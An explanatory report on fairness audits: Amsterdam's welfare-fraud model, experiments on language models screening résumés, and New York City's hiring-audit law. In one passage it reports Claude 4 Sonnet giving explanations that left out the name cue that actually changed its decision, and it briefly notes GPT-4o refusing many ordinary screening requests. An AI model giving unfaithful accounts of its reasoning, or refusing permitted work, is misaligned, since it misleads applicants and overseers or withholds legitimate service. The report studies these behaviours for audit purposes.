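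The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, since the city only has to find out whether the applications it flags merited investigation. But equal false positive shares conflict with equal false positive rates whenever base rates differ. Even if the model had met the city's standard perfectly, wrongly flagging exactly 15% of each group, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who merited no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

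The theorems rule out equality on certain sets of measures, but a badly made model can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) shows that for some unequal base rates, the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and overall accuracy can all be equal across groups, although flagging rates cannot be equal if the first two are. Bell (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reports that many models come close to equality on all three rates in the equation if auditors tolerate small gaps and the base rates differ only moderately. An auditor could not settle the matter by adding measures, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair.

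All these results depend on the labels being correct. If Amsterdam's investigators were quicker to find fault with foreigners, the real base rates may have been closer together than 47% and 60%. Some of the model's "correct" flags on foreigners would also have been mistakes, which no measure in the table would count.

### The test and the correction

In a trial it called the pre-pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

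The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports concluded that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the bias by nationality, the data scientists reweighted the training records. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. A common formula sets each category's weight to the number of records it would have if nationality and faults were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has. Here is the calculation for an invented set of 1,000 records, of which 522 are faulty.

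| Training records | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, faulty | 282 | 313 | 1.11 |
| Western, in order | 318 | 287 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, faulty | 240 | 209 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, in order | 160 | 191 | 1.20 |

During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.20 counts 1.2 times as much as a mistake on an unweighted record. After weighting, 52% of the records in each group count as faulty, so non-Western nationality no longer helps the model predict fault. But nationality was not one of Smart Check's 15 features. The weights could change the model's behaviour only through those features, which also describe people the correction was not meant to affect.

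The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected from the arithmetic above. The city did not try to correct the bias against men.

The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and the correction widened the gap. The features may have linked parents with immigrants, but nobody has shown this. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, its spokesperson later told the journalists. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to women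 with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

A correction can also make a model look fair by changing the test. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a check against data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Amsterdam avoided the crudest form of this mistake because it also had recent applications to test on. But if it used the same recent applications to choose the weights and to test them, the result would tend to look better than it was.

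### The pilot reverses the bias

According to Lighthouse Reports, the corrected model screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the share of flags that were justified barely improved. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be.

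The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It dates the pilot from April to August and reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, and it is hard to choose between them because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare with the model's.

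In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Whether chance could explain the reversal

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center, which does not break the total down by sex or nationality. The journalists also do not report a test of statistical significance. As a rough calculation, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged 12.2% of women, or about 98 women against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

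If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. The strength of the evidence for bias against women therefore depends on the rate of wrongful flags, which the published accounts omit. For nationality, they give only the direction of the gap, though Lighthouse Reports calls it substantial. Two reversals are harder to attribute to chance than one, but they are not independent evidence if the proportion of women differed between nationalities.

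Chance could therefore explain at least part of the reversal, and the city's word "inconclusive" seems fair. At the lower of those two rates, an auditor would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times the number of applications in the pilot, for an 80% probability of detecting a gap of 22%. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months of testing. If 1,600 applications took three months, twelve months would have supplied roughly the number needed.

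### What else may have caused it

The data distribution certainly shifted between training and use. The city trained Smart Check on records in which more than half of the people had merited investigation, then used it on ordinary applicants, who merited it far less often. A model used this way tends to give scores that are too high. Lighthouse Reports infers from the high ratio of false positives to false negatives that the threshold was too low for the pilot, and thinks the city could easily have raised it. This is a good explanation of why the model flagged too many people.

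It does not explain as easily why the errors moved from one group to another. The pre-pilot also used ordinary applications, with the same mismatch, yet the corrected model seemed fair by nationality there. If the reversal was real, something must have differed between the two trials. The applicants may have differed, since those in the pilot applied at least a year later. If foreign applicants in 2023 had fewer of the traits that the model associated with faults, weights based on older records would have overcorrected. A threshold that is too low can also change the gap between two groups if their scores are spread differently. The published evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations.

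The labels could also explain the bias in the pilot. A false positive is a flag that an investigator later judged unnecessary, so the measured bias would change if investigators' judgement changed, even if the model did not. In the pilot, women and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often, as they had been by caseworkers, which suggests that investigators may have cleared these applicants more readily. But investigators had also judged the flags in the pre-pilot, where the first model showed the opposite pattern, so their habits would have to have changed in between.

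### What the city and its critics concluded

De Koning told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team saw this as a reason to keep testing. Groot Wassink thought he could not have justified continuing with a pilot that had shown enormous bias. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, but suggested that the city may have started with too complicated a system.

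Beyond the statistics, De Zwart considered it illegitimate to judge people by predictions of behaviour that nobody can really predict, and he thought the tests had encouraged officials to continue with a bad idea. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and its usefulness did not justify that risk. Amnesty International takes a similar view of all such systems and wants a ban on government risk profiling (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*, in a Dutch magazine on local government).

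The city stopped the model because it could not rule out discrimination. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. This seems the best argument against the decision, since the caseworkers had already failed the standard applied to the model. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, according to the Pulitzer Center, had postponed it several times.

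Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the project as a test of whether careful development can make such systems fair, since Amsterdam had followed all the usual advice and still failed. One pilot with uncertain statistics is too little evidence to answer that question. It better supports a narrower point made by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Developers often optimise a model subject to a constraint such as equal selection of men and women, but "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and many have little to do with the reason for wanting equality. Reweighting was one of those ways, and Amsterdam knew little about why it had worked.

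### What outsiders could check

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that officials ran on the real data before returning totals. The newsroom suggests this kind of remote access could become a model for auditing public systems without exposing private records.

The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the numbers, although they saw no sign that it had. The city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test records. Its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were essentially the same.

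The totals covered eight groupings, each counted separately: sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. They were enough to reveal the problem for parents, but they cannot show how the model treated immigrant women, the group in de Zwart's letter. An outside auditor would have had to ask the city for a further test of each combination they wanted to check.

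### Monitored pilots compared with no test at all

The city discovered the reversal through its own monitoring, without a complaint or a lawsuit. A monitored pilot is a third way to find harm, alongside audits before launch and challenges from the people affected. It tests the model on current applicants and with the staff who act on its flags. The organisation running the pilot can compare hundreds of cases and can stop it.

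The main drawback of a pilot is that people may be harmed while the organisation collects the evidence. Amsterdam could have learned more from the same number of applicants. If it had assigned some applications at random to caseworkers and the rest to the model, it could have compared the two over the same period. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would have shown what the model missed and allowed a sound estimate of the false positive rate, but it would also have led to more needless investigations. Even with these changes, 1,600 applications would have been too few to reveal much about small subgroups.

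Using a model without testing it for bias can be considerably worse. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank every welfare recipient in the city by risk, and selected an average of about 1,000 a year for investigation. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The code contained a script to test whether the model flagged some groups disproportionately, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

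The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its training data. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They repeated this for other characteristics and for combinations of them. Being female, being young, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. The journalists could not tell whether error rates also differed between groups, because Rotterdam did not release investigation outcomes by group.

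Rotterdam said it had suspended the model after internal assessments revealed bias that it could not remove. By then the city had used the model for about four years, while Amsterdam used Smart Check for only a few months. Rotterdam's model used sex and language directly, so even a simple audit would probably have caught it. Amsterdam's audit caught the first version of Smart Check, which never screened a live application.

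### What a flagged applicant could do

An applicant in Amsterdam had little chance of finding the bias. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes how one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. It mentions no notice to the people flagged and no procedure for objecting to a flag. The entry still states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the city stopped the pilot because it lacked assurance of this. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot.

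Even a good right of appeal against refusals would have missed most of the harm that the city was measuring. If all goes well, an applicant wrongly flagged for investigation still gets the benefit, after a delay and perhaps a home visit, and so has no refusal to appeal. A woman who was wrongly flagged also could not have known that men received fewer wrong flags.

Even when an applicant had a decision to contest, winning did not necessarily change the system. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three in the Netherlands, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office had been secretly recording visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits, and she challenged it in court and won. Dutch policy continued to give investigators wide powers to examine people's private lives, the Pulitzer Center notes.

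Amsterdam's welfare recipients had more influence as a group, before the launch. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about Smart Check in late 2021. It objected to using year of birth as a risk factor, among other things, and the city removed age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the whole project, arguing that it infringed recipients' rights in order to catch a small number of irregularities, but the city went ahead. The council could identify suspect features from a list, but nobody could have told from such a list which groups the corrected model would wrongly flag.

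## Language models screening résumés: results that change with the prompt and the context

Amsterdam's model used 15 features and one threshold, so an auditor could at least list what went into a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes free text. An employer using one to screen applicants writes a prompt that may include the résumé, the job advert, a description of the company and instructions on how selective to be. Any phrase in the prompt can change the effect of any other, including the applicant's name. In several experiments, models that passed a test for discrimination under one prompt failed it under another.

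### What a matched-résumé test measures

Most of these experiments use matched résumés, which list identical qualifications and differ only in cues to identity, such as the name. Economists first used the method on human employers. In one American field experiment, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the same résumés with Black-sounding names, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) recount in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*.

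Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés to a model twice, once with a Black-sounding name and once with a White-sounding one.

| | White-named version accepted | White-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Black-named version accepted | 400 | 90 |
| Black-named version rejected | 30 | 480 |

The selection rates are 49% and 43%, a gap of 6 points and an impact ratio of 88%. But the decision differed between the two versions of 120 résumés, twice as many as the gap alone would account for, because some differences favored one version and some the other, so they partly cancelled. If they had split 60 to 60, the gap would have been zero. Some of the 120 may also be noise, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor can estimate the noise by submitting the same version twice.

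The method is useful for a pre-deployment audit because it doesn't require anyone to know which applicants would have done the job well, or to have recorded their race. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference in results must come from the cues the auditor changed.

Changing only the name on a résumé comes closer to testing for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. If a model lowers scores for career breaks, which more women than men have, the test will miss the disparity because a man and a woman with the same break will get the same score. A name may suggest social class or nationality as well as race. The results apply only to the prompts the auditor tried, and the employer may use different ones.

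### Adding a company to the prompt

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could almost eliminate the gaps between matched candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether such instructions still worked when the prompt more closely resembled one a company would write. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal treatment.

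With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the company's careers page. Mistral Small, an open-weight model, had a gap in interview rates that grew from about 2 points to 11. The three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given the text from Meta's careers page and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out brief reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

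The largest gaps were about 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for single combinations of model, context and instruction. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page of causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

They conclude that anti-bias prompts are fragile but do not identify a cause. Part of the explanation may be that the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates under the simple prompts, so few candidates were close enough to rejection for a name to matter. With the realistic details, the models accepted 40% to 83%. The gap also returned under the top-10% rule, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the instructions may never have removed the preference, and an auditor should test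 a model at the selection rate the employer intends to use.

Switching from the simple prompt to the realistic one would also take Mistral Small from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it. With the simple prompt, the model accepted about 87% of candidates, and a 2-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 98%. With the realistic prompt, it accepted about 40%, and an 11-point gap means acceptance rates of roughly 45% for one group and 34% for the other, a ratio of about 76%.

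Karvonen and Marks removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network to each one, choosing either historically Black colleges or mostly White ones in the same regions. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing names may therefore not be enough to hide a candidate's race.

### Explanations that leave out the name

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one pair, the model recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams", citing two decades of experience and transferable skills. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

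This makes discrimination hard to show on appeal. An appeal by Todd Baker, like Nadia's, would start from the stated reasons. Neither he nor the reviewer would see the other version of the résumé, which is the evidence that the name made a difference.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about candidates of one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents the attribute. While the model reads a real résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

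v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 2 and 6 on this scale, the edit sets every candidate to 4.

The edit reduced the gaps in the open-weight models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of invented cases. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

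In the realistic setting, the edit also raised the acceptance rate of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. Raising the less favoured group to the other's level would add only half the gap to the average, or about 6 points if the gap were 12. The edit must therefore have changed more than the gap, and an employer would want to know whether the model still picked good candidates.

The method also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer using a closed commercial model does not have. It needs a separate direction for each attribute, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race (Black or White) and sex (male or female).

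### Equally good summaries, unequal interviews

An employer may use a language model to summarise résumés and leave the decision to a manager. The model then makes no selections from which to compute an impact ratio, so an auditor might compare the quality of the summaries instead. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows how this comparison can mislead the auditor.

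Researchers had GPT-4o write 250 nameless résumés for social workers, then made four copies of each, one each with a typical White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Five small language models summarised the résumés. The researchers scored each summary by ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference summary's wording it reproduces. Every model scored almost equally across the four groups, with differences of no more than 0.02. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so an employer relying on this test might well have chosen it.

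Another language model, acting as the hiring manager, then chose whom to interview from the summaries. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White candidates about 5 points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's, the largest gap was less than 2 points. When Llama-2-7B summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the choices were much less biased, so most of the bias seems to have come from the summaries.

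In one example, another model, Qwen-2, summarized the same résumé under two names, and the less favorable summary got the higher ROUGE score. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 and the one for "John Harris" scored 0.33, but Harris's was longer and more positive, and the simulated manager interviewed him and not Hernandez. Zollo and colleagues suggest comparing the length and tone of summaries, and how often they mention qualities that the job requires. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama-2-7B on all of these measures.

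The 5-point gap is suggestive, but it comes from a net difference of only 12 or 13 résumés. If names had changed 40 decisions, 26 one way and 14 the other, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. The simulated manager is a larger limitation, because a human manager might care more or less about a longer summary. Zollo and colleagues present the experiment as a plausible scenario rather than a faithful model of hiring.

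The same paper compares single-prompt tests with tests that use a conversation, though not in hiring. The researchers sent chatbots prompts designed to provoke toxic replies about gay people, either alone or after up to five exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the prompt came alone, but better when it followed other exchanges. In a related test about women, the ranking of four chatbots depended on which model had generated the hostile prompts. With one reasonable choice of prompt-writing model, the chatbot that was worst overall looked the best. A developer could deliberately choose a favourable test, or benefit from one unintentionally.

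### A salary, a list of jobs and a recommendation

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. Each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The researchers planned almost 1.5 million requests.

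When the models considered the whole profile, every model estimated a higher average salary for the male version in both roles, by 1% to 2.8%. The job lists differed much less, with a managerial job listed first 0.5 to 2 percentage points more often for men. The recommendations used more words for warmth to describe women and more words for assertiveness to describe men, but much of this difference came from repeating adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumés.

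An auditor also needs to measure how much a model's lists vary when the prompt stays the same. The top five jobs for a man and a woman with the same résumé often had few titles in common, but this difference may not be due to gender. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists varied just as much when it received an identical prompt twice.

A verdict on these models therefore depends on which output the auditor picks. The results for one output would also be hard to predict from another. Karvonen and Marks found that models preferred women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports both patterns. On average, the models it tested were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and tended to rate her as better qualified. Most still offered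 her less money, though the overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

### How much was the name?

The male and female résumés in the main experiment differed in wording as well as names. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female ones "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and gave some male names the female wording and some female names the male wording. They left out GPT-3.5, which had been retired. The table shows how much each influence raised the male salary in the ordinary recruiter role, as a percentage of the average female salary.

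| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The name accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap in the three models where it had a clear effect. In GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounted for the whole gap. An auditor who changed only the names would have cleared GPT-4o-mini and underestimated the gap in the others.

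It is harder to decide whether the effect of the wording is discrimination. "Technical lead" may tell an employer something relevant about a candidate's work. But if women with the same experience tend to describe it differently, the wording is also a proxy for sex. The experiment cannot show how often they do, because a language model generated the wording and the researchers did not ask people how gendered it seemed.

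Telling the models to behave fairly helped only a little. Giving them the role of a senior expert reduced the salary gap in seven of fifteen comparisons and increased it in two. Asking for a salary "based on the name only", while still supplying the full résumé, increased the gap for most of the models.

### Job adverts and newer models

The job advert can also affect the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a Japanese recruitment company, kept the candidates' qualifications constant and changed the adverts. The six small open-weight models they tested gave women lower scores when an advert stressed competition and dominance, and language about cooperation partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. These biases are the opposite of the consistent preference for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks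 found, so that preference does not hold for language models in general. The two studies also differ in method, since Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race or sex outright and used much smaller models.

Most of these studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and some of Zollo's summarisers were weak even in 2024. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The researchers converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format and tried each with 24 names. On a ten-point scale, résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher than the same résumés with men's names. The gap was clear in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only Llama 3.3's was too small to distinguish from chance.

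Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference to the average gap, and in Llama the preference became statistically significant. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of requests, apparently because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety filter. The names were the only gender cue that Hoffstedde and colleagues varied, so removing them may work less well on real résumés that mention a women's sports team or an all-male school.

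None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to them. An employer would have to test the model it uses and retest it whenever the supplier updates it.

### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

Even a thorough test of the model leaves out the person who reads its answer. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This review would be a useful safeguard if recruiters noticed and corrected biased recommendations.

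*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to biased hiring recommendations. The researchers recruited 528 Americans online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview for a job. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one was a plainly unqualified man. The researchers created the recommendations but told participants that an AI system had made them. The "moderate" bias matched the average bias of three real language models in a separate résumé-ranking test, and the "severe" version recommended candidates of one race only.

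The researchers discarded trials in which someone picked the unqualified man, so every remaining shortlist had two men from one group and one from the other. The share of shortlists with a White majority therefore determines the impact ratio. If 75% of shortlists have a White majority, White candidates are selected 87.5% of the time and the others 62.5%, a ratio of 71%. The results below are for high-status jobs.

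| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | Shortlists with a White majority | Implied impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 99% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 71% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 58% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 71% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 57% |

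Participants treated the groups almost equally when they had no recommendations, and reproduced the bias almost exactly when the recommendations were moderately biased. They resisted severe bias slightly, but the ratio could not have fallen below 50% because everyone had to choose at least one candidate from each group.

Participants' opinions of the system did little to reduce its influence on them. Those who called its recommendations poor still moved by about 45 points towards non-White candidates when it severely favoured those candidates for high-status jobs. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. According to the university's announcement, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations through reaction times. In the paper, however, Wilson and colleagues describe only a trend, and none of the direct comparisons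 between groups was statistically significant.

Professional recruiters who have more time and are responsible for the result might do better than online volunteers, but there is some evidence against relying on this. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI tended to accept its advice. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the researchers behind the online experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

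The Uniform Guidelines allow for a human stage that makes up for a biased score, but in this test the recruiters mostly passed the bias on. An auditor who wants to know how a hiring process treats applicants therefore has to test the recruiters and the model together.

### How far realistic tests could go

A defender of pre-deployment audits could reasonably reply that these findings show the weakness of unrealistic tests, and that employers should run better ones. An employer can fix its own prompt, so it does not need to know how a model behaves under every other prompt. It can test the model on its current adverts and past applications, at the selection rate it intends to use, and vary names and wording separately. It can also repeat some requests to measure noise, and have its own recruiters decide on a sample of the results.

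An employer could afford much of this testing. If changing the name changes 15% of decisions, an employer that wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap would need about 470 résumés for each context. Six yes-or-no choices about the prompt, such as whether to describe the company's culture or ask for reasons, make 64 contexts. With twelve versions of each résumé, the test would take about 360,000 requests, roughly a quarter of the number Keita and colleagues planned.

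But each further choice doubles the number of contexts, so twenty choices make more than a million. An employer could test a random sample, which would give a good estimate of the average gap and some idea of how much it varies, but could miss a rare combination with a large gap. The employer also cannot test adverts that nobody has written yet or later changes to the prompt. Tests with recruiters are slower still. Wilson and colleagues obtained only 1,526 usable decisions from 528 participants.

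Fixing the prompt and limiting who can change it would make the audit more informative but reduce flexibility. The employer could also keep testing after launch by resubmitting a sample of real applications with the names changed. This would cover prompts that nobody had anticipated, but, as in Amsterdam's pilot, the model would already have affected real applicants.

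## New York City's hiring law: what a required bias audit measures

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain software to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that the software is being used. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. The audit is a short calculation of impact ratios, much simpler than an experiment with matched résumés, and the law doesn't require employers to act on the result.

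### Which tools count and who may audit them

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit, even though another employer using the same product may need one.

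This definition could exclude tools that strongly influence hiring decisions. In the online experiment on recruiters, people made the final choice but reproduced a moderately biased recommendation almost exactly. An employer could call such a recommendation one factor among several and skip the audit. A language model that only summarises résumés would probably also fall outside the law, because the rule covers predictions and classifications.

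The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure one exists.

### The required calculation

The auditor computes an impact ratio for each category of applicant, using the categories on federal reporting forms. There are two categories for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the two combined, so a full audit has 23 impact ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants.

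The rule illustrates this with a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Comparison | Lowest impact ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82% | Women |
| Race or ethnicity | 58% | White |
| Sex and race combined | 33% | Asian women |

The largest gap is in the combined categories, but it is based on only 12 Asian women. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the records, because a rate based on so few people is unreliable. The summary must still give the category's size and rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

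An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity among the applicants who get interviews. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 100%. If the employer interviews the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 25%.

The law does not require any comparison by age or disability, and it does not set a pass mark. The department confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result. Under this law, an employer could publish the 33% figure above and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

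### Publication and notice

Employers must post the summary in the employment section of their website before they use the tool, and keep it there for at least six months after they last use it. The summary must give the source of the data and, for each category, the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, but a general notice on the website is enough.

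The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, if one is available. The rule expressly does not require employers to provide an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. Applicants can also ask what type of data the tool collects and from where. The law does not entitle them to their score or to a reason for rejection.

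### Records from a tool already in use

An audit under this law often takes place after the tool has been deployed. The auditor must normally use historical data, which the rule defines as records of the tool's use on real applicants or employees. An employer that is new to a tool may rely on other employers' records or on test data, but it may not rely on test data once it has enough records of its own. The yearly audit is therefore partly monitoring, and could detect effects of real adverts and applicants that a test before launch would miss.

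However, the department has set no standards for test data and lets auditors decide whether the historical data are sufficient. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some of these audits used randomly generated numbers as the applicants' scores, so their results don't show how the tool treats anyone.

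### How pooled data can hide discrimination

Employers that use the same tool may pool their records for a single audit. Suppose two of them do so, with these results.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50% |
| Employer B | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Pooled | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 100% |

Suppose employer A selects women at half the rate of men, and employer B selects men at half the rate of women. Both may publish the 100% ratio from their pooled data. In the invented screening model, pooling across age groups hid the low selection rate for older women in the same way.

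Pooling can hide one employer's bias even when no other employer has the opposite bias. If employer A adds its 200 records to 9,800 from employers that select 40% of both sexes, the pooled ratio is 99%, and the summary would give a reader no reason to suspect employer A. Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer has. Suppose employer C selects half of its 160 male and 40 female applicants, while employer D selects a tenth of its 40 male and 160 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but together they select 84 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, a ratio of 43%.

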